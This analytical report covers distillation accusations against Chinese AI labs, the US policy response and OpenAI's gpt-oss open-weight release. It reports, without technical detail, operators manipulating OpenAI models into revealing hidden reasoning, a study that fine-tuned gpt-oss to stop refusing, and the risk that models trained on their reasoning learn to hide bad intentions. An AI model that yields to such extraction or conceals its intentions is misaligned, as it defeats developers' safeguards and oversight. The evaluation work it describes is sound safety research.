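Many people in Washington treated the accusation as settled. Moolenaar said that Chinese companies would continue to exploit American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". In *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, presented distillation as a way around American chip controls. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used "external data"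 to improve the model. Almost every developer uses external data, and the phrase does not mean data from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's figures

Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures for its own accusations, which OpenAI had not done. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, which had dominated the American debate for a year, was responsible for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

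DeepSeek's requests were well chosen, however. Anthropic said DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. It said DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, the latter probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through information attached to the requests, and that the accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing. OpenAI's account is more believable because the grading matches what it had told the committee in April 2025. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the same companies.

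CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 was 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS claims that the extracted text, "even divided among the three" companies, would exceed that set by orders of magnitude.

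If the companies had taken equal amounts, each would have between 50 billion and 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's set, so the claim would still be overstated. But the amounts were not equal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its share was between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's set but still enough to matter in fine-tuning. Anthropic also counted only what it had detected on its own service.

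### The government's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent a memorandum on distillation to the heads of federal departments. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but he named no companies. According to The Next Web, the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold those responsible accountable. It imposed no penalty. Kratsios sent it three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

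Kratsios made more measured claims about the results of distillation than some of the people who cited him. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that the copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but he worried that they let foreign companies sell something similar for less. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also repeated the argument that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out safeguards.

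A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, CNAS was still urging Congress to enact it. A week after the committee vote, two House chairmen opened an investigation into Chinese models. Their announcement, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), shows that they were worried about how many Americans had begun to use the models, as well as about copying.

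The government came closest to punishing DeepSeek in June, when a panel of several agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026), the reported ground was DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence services, so distillation was apparently not the reason.

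A listing might not have stopped distillation. The Commerce Department does not treat answering an API request as a controlled export, so CNAS argues that American companies might still have been free to serve a listed customer. Closing that gap would take a new law or an emergency order from the president.

In July Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that covert, large-scale distillation was unacceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that administration officials had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. The security agencies' September advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek. But Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reported that, as of 15 October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

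The restrictions that did arrive in November concerned chips. From 19 November, a Commerce Department rule required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Days later, the department blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others over the risk that they would divert chips, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

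### Moonshot and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's most detailed public accusation, made on 30 September 2026, was against Moonshot. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that OpenAI stopped a campaign, active since early July, to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the chain of thought it has hidden from users since o1. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning and did not break its encryption or enter a database. If that is right, copiers can now get some of the hidden reasoning, and OpenAI would have a stronger trade secret claim than it had against DeepSeek in 2025.

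OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for this. As in January 2025, news coverage stated the accusation more bluntly than OpenAI did. OpenAI had called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation" and linked parts of it to individuals, but Ruberry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot itself of distilling on a wide scale to improve its own models.

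On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, the most powerful model OpenAI had released. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters summary, says that the two companies relied "heavily" on Astra's outputs to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter.

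This is better evidence against DeepSeek than OpenAI's own statements, because it identifies both the teacher and the student models and doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims. However, the sources are anonymous, and the report is about a model released 21 months after R1. OpenAI released Astra in early September and DeepSeek launched its upgrade on 17 October. Six weeks is enough time to fine-tune an existing model on new data but probably not to train a new base model, which suggests that the help DeepSeek got was with fine-tuning.

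### OpenAI's countermeasures

OpenAI has added to its defences since it started hiding o1's chain of thought and closing suspicious accounts. In April 2025 it began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. According to CNAS, American developers and cloud companies also watch for suspicious patterns of use, run automated checks on requests and review stored logs.

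Identity checks are weaker against people who buy access from a reseller than against OpenAI's direct customers, because the name on the account belongs to someone else. Cloud companies that sell the same models also promise their customers privacy, which limits what they can tell the developer. CNAS therefore recommends that American companies share warning signs, and that the government confirm that doing so breaks neither antitrust nor privacy law. Stricter checks also burden honest customers, and Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

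By late November 2026, some evidence suggested that the defences were working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese developers. The main example was Z.AI, which had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but had not done so. One person blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The report also said that Moonshot might have to wait a year or longer between major models instead of six months, but it attributed this to losing access to overseas computing.

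One delayed model and one anonymous explanation are weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week, and said it performed as well as much larger ones. If The Information is right, OpenAI's defences had not kept DeepSeek from using Astra a few weeks earlier. Still, if blocking distillation delayed GLM-5.5, the delay is more direct evidence of distillation's value than the number of exchanges, because it suggests that Z.AI could not easily replace the data.

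### Security problem or sales pitch

CNAS makes the fullest case that OpenAI is describing a real threat. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and distillation lets Chinese developers use American computers to produce training data, saving their own chips for other work. Stronger Chinese models could help hackers who have already broken into American telephone networks and infrastructure. CNAS admits that nobody can measure the gain, because that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but neither it nor the agencies' advisory shows how much.

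OpenAI wanted most of these policies before R1 drew attention in Washington, which supports a commercial explanation for its lobbying. It sells subscriptions and API access, while DeepSeek gives similar models away. Bans on Chinese models would remove a cheap competitor, and a broad right to train on copyrighted work would help OpenAI against the publishers suing it. "Democratic AI" is also partly a product. In May 2025, OpenAI's stated principles for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for foreign governments, included a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", a phrase that would exclude a model built in France under French law.

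OpenAI influenced the House committee's 2025 report, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* pointed out, so the report adds little independent support for the company's position. Anthropic's figures and The Information's reporting are more useful because they did not come from OpenAI.

OpenAI's warning could be true even if the company benefits from it, so each policy it requested should be judged by whether it would address the threat. Sharing information about suspicious accounts and checking customers' identities clearly would. Chip controls might, since a developer needs computing power to train on whatever it copies. The argument is much weaker for the two requests that would spare OpenAI the most trouble in the US, overriding state AI laws and treating training on copyrighted work as fair use, because neither would make it harder for DeepSeek to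 collect OpenAI's outputs.

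## From "the wrong side of history" to open-weight models

While OpenAI was asking Washington to help stop others from copying its models, it was also preparing to release some for anyone to download. Its last open language model was GPT-2, which it released in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. From 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API. OpenAI explained that paying customers would fund its research and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had also justified keeping its models closed by saying that Chinese companies would use open ones to improve their own.

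Altman had considered changing this policy before DeepSeek existed. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Willison, 2026), he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had just released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Altman thought releasing the model would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and make it harder for new projects to raise money. OpenAI did not release such a model.

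### What Altman said on Reddit

On 31 January 2025, two days after OpenAI's statement about distillation, Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research". Altman replied that the company was discussing it. *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) quotes the rest of his answer: "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He said OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy", but that "not everyone at openai shares this view" and that it was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, then chief product officer, added that OpenAI had made no final decision.

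The remark was Altman's personal opinion, though people often quote it as a confession by the company. It did not commit OpenAI to anything or mention DeepSeek. When another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman called R1 a very good model and said that OpenAI would produce better ones but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", Fortune reported. A company loses less by publishing a model when its rivals already give away something nearly as good.

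### Letting users see more of the reasoning

R1 affected OpenAI's products within three weeks. When a Reddit user asked about showing the models' reasoning, Altman promised a more detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us". Weil was more cautious, saying that showing the whole chain of thought "leads to competitive distillation", according to a TechCrunch story that Kowatek republished as *Sam Altman* (2025).

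On 6 February OpenAI began showing users a fuller account of how its newest reasoning model, o3-mini, reasoned. They had previously seen only brief summaries, which were sometimes wrong. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) explains that the model still reasoned out of sight, then removed unsafe content from the raw text and simplified complicated ideas before users saw anything. Developers had wanted more detail because the old summaries made it hard to see how to improve their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

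Developers need to see a model's false starts and corrections to understand why it failed, but these details also help people train a student model to copy it. Rewriting the reasoning removes many of these details, so a student model learns less from it, but users can't check whether the rewritten version matches what the original model did. OpenAI has kept the raw reasoning of its best models hidden, and in its 2026 complaint about Moonshot, it said people had found a way to extract it.

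### The open-weight plan

Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model in the coming months. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that open models would spread democratic AI while closed ones protected America's strategic advantage. His submission to the White House that month had called open versus closed a "false choice". Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". He predicted that OpenAI would release a model that was big but not too big, to avoid competing with the ones it sold.

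OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June Altman said it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. In July he postponed it again for more safety tests, without setting a new date. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* also gives safety as the reason for the July delay.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks but uses only a few for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model uses 4 of 128 subnetworks at a time and the smaller one uses 4 of 32. OpenAI also compressed most of the parameters to about four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single high-end chip and the smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

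On general benchmarks, the model card compares the two models only with OpenAI's own. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years so it can stop* that the company declined to compare them with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models and left that to others. The table lists OpenAI's scores beside those DeepSeek published for R1-0528, its May 2025 update of R1. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many fields.

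| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion | 37 billion |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| AIME 2024 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9% | 10.9% | 17.7% |

The larger model roughly matched R1-0528 with about a sixth of the parameters. It was better at competition mathematics and slightly worse on tests that require more knowledge. Models with fewer parameters tend to store fewer facts, and without web access gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA incorrectly. Each company ran its own tests, so differences of a point or two mean little.

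Rao's prediction was about right. The larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid models, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI kept the open-weight models' training data private and only briefly described how it had taught them to reason, whereas DeepSeek had explained its method in detail. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that OpenAI had built the open-weight models from publicly known components, which let it release something useful without revealing how its best models work.

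According to its model card, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that would cost $4.2 million, less than the $5.6 million estimate for V3 that alarmed investors in January 2025. OpenAI's chips were more expensive to rent, and neither figure includes research or staff. But DeepSeek's estimate was evidently a normal price for one training run of a model in this class.

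### What the licence allows

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the gpt-oss models, and it does not forbid training a competitor on their output. OpenAI's ban on such training covers only its own services, so it doesn't apply to someone running a downloaded copy. DeepSeek could therefore distil gpt-oss openly, just as R1's licence lets OpenAI distil R1.

It could even train on the full chain of thought, which gpt-oss shows. OpenAI says it avoided training the models to make this text look acceptable, because a model trained that way can learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. It advises developers to filter the raw text before showing it to users. OpenAI is much less open with the chains of thought of its paid models, but it had less to lose with gpt-oss, because a company trying to catch up with OpenAI's best model would gain little from copying one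 that was only about as good as R1-0528.

### Testing the model for misuse

OpenAI cannot recall a downloaded model or monitor its use, and anyone can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers of open-weight models had mostly tested whether the version they released would refuse such requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch, and they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

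They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They compared its performance with that of o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

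A model reaches OpenAI's "High" danger threshold in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was clearly better than the Chinese models at working out why unpublished laboratory procedures had failed, but had little or no lead over them on the other tests. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web access.

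The hacking training helped very little and left the model no better than o3. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models they used as a baseline or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This flaw helps OpenAI's case because it means the comparison overstates the extra risk from gpt-oss.

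A more serious objection is that comparing a model with existing ones doesn't show whether the existing ones are already too dangerous. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last, together they can reach a dangerous level without any one release appearing to be the cause. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Without a limit on absolute risk, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI tested against such a limit, its High threshold.

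The baseline also changed during the tests. OpenAI started with R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI uses them in the model card to argue that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance a few weeks earlier, before those releases. SecureBio had finished its tests by the time they came out, so OpenAI made those comparisons itself.

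OpenAI had SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

### Did DeepSeek cause the release?

Altman gave his clearest answer in August 2025, in remarks to CNBC reported in Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025). Without an open model from OpenAI, he said, the world would be "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this factor "loomed large" in the decision, though it was not the only one. He was describing Chinese models in general, and NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next-gen AI advances* mentions Kimi K2 alongside DeepSeek.

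OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that startups and developers wanted to customise models, run them on their own machines and keep control of their data. Rao gave Goldman the examples of a bank that won't send customer data to an outside cloud and a factory whose machines have no internet connection. OpenAI could not serve either with a model that ran only on remote servers. Rao thought OpenAI also wanted to take influence among developers away from Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open ones in the West, and he did not think the plan was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek.

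Altman's 2022 email shows that the idea of releasing an open model, and the wish to get ahead of rivals, predated DeepSeek. But OpenAI didn't act on the idea for more than two years, then announced an open model ten weeks after R1 came out. Customer demand doesn't explain this timing well, because customers had wanted to control their own data for years. DeepSeek probably prompted OpenAI to act on an idea it had already been discussing.

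DeepSeek may also have influenced the form of the release. Interconnected's *From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss* argues that R1 paved the way for gpt-oss, another open-weight reasoning model. Without R1, OpenAI might well have released an open model eventually, but there is little reason to think it would have done so in August 2025.

Altman's explanation also fit OpenAI's case to the government. On release day, he said he was excited for the world to build on an American open system "based on democratic values". OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) described the models as part of OpenAI for Countries.

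### Open-weight models by late 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that classify content using rules the user writes. Its main releases have remained closed. Between 22 September and 4 November 2026, OpenAI listed several new models and features, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, all available through ChatGPT or its API.

Chinese open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones than gpt-oss did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. The gap was wider in professional work such as writing reports, where Anthropic's Fable 5 clearly led K3. Most of these results came from the companies themselves.

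Chinese models are also popular with developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used there in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. That month DeepSeek overtook Google as the provider receiving the most requests on OpenRouter. These figures exaggerate the Chinese share of the market because they leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Google. They still suggest that gpt-oss did not prevent the outcome that worried Altman.

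Price is a large part of the appeal. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists a million output tokens at $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Fable 5. American companies were building on Chinese models long before the gap in capability became this small. Perplexity, an American search company, apparently based its research tool on R1 in early 2025, and Wallace and colleagues used that tool to estimate what R1 could do with web access. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models by July 2026. Hsiao presents this as evidence that the borrowing goes both ways, but the American companies have permission, since the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

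Other American companies have returned to open weights. In August 2026 Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of a more powerful one, Muse Spark 1.2. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg used the occasion to contrast Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models and have lobbied the government for help against distillation.
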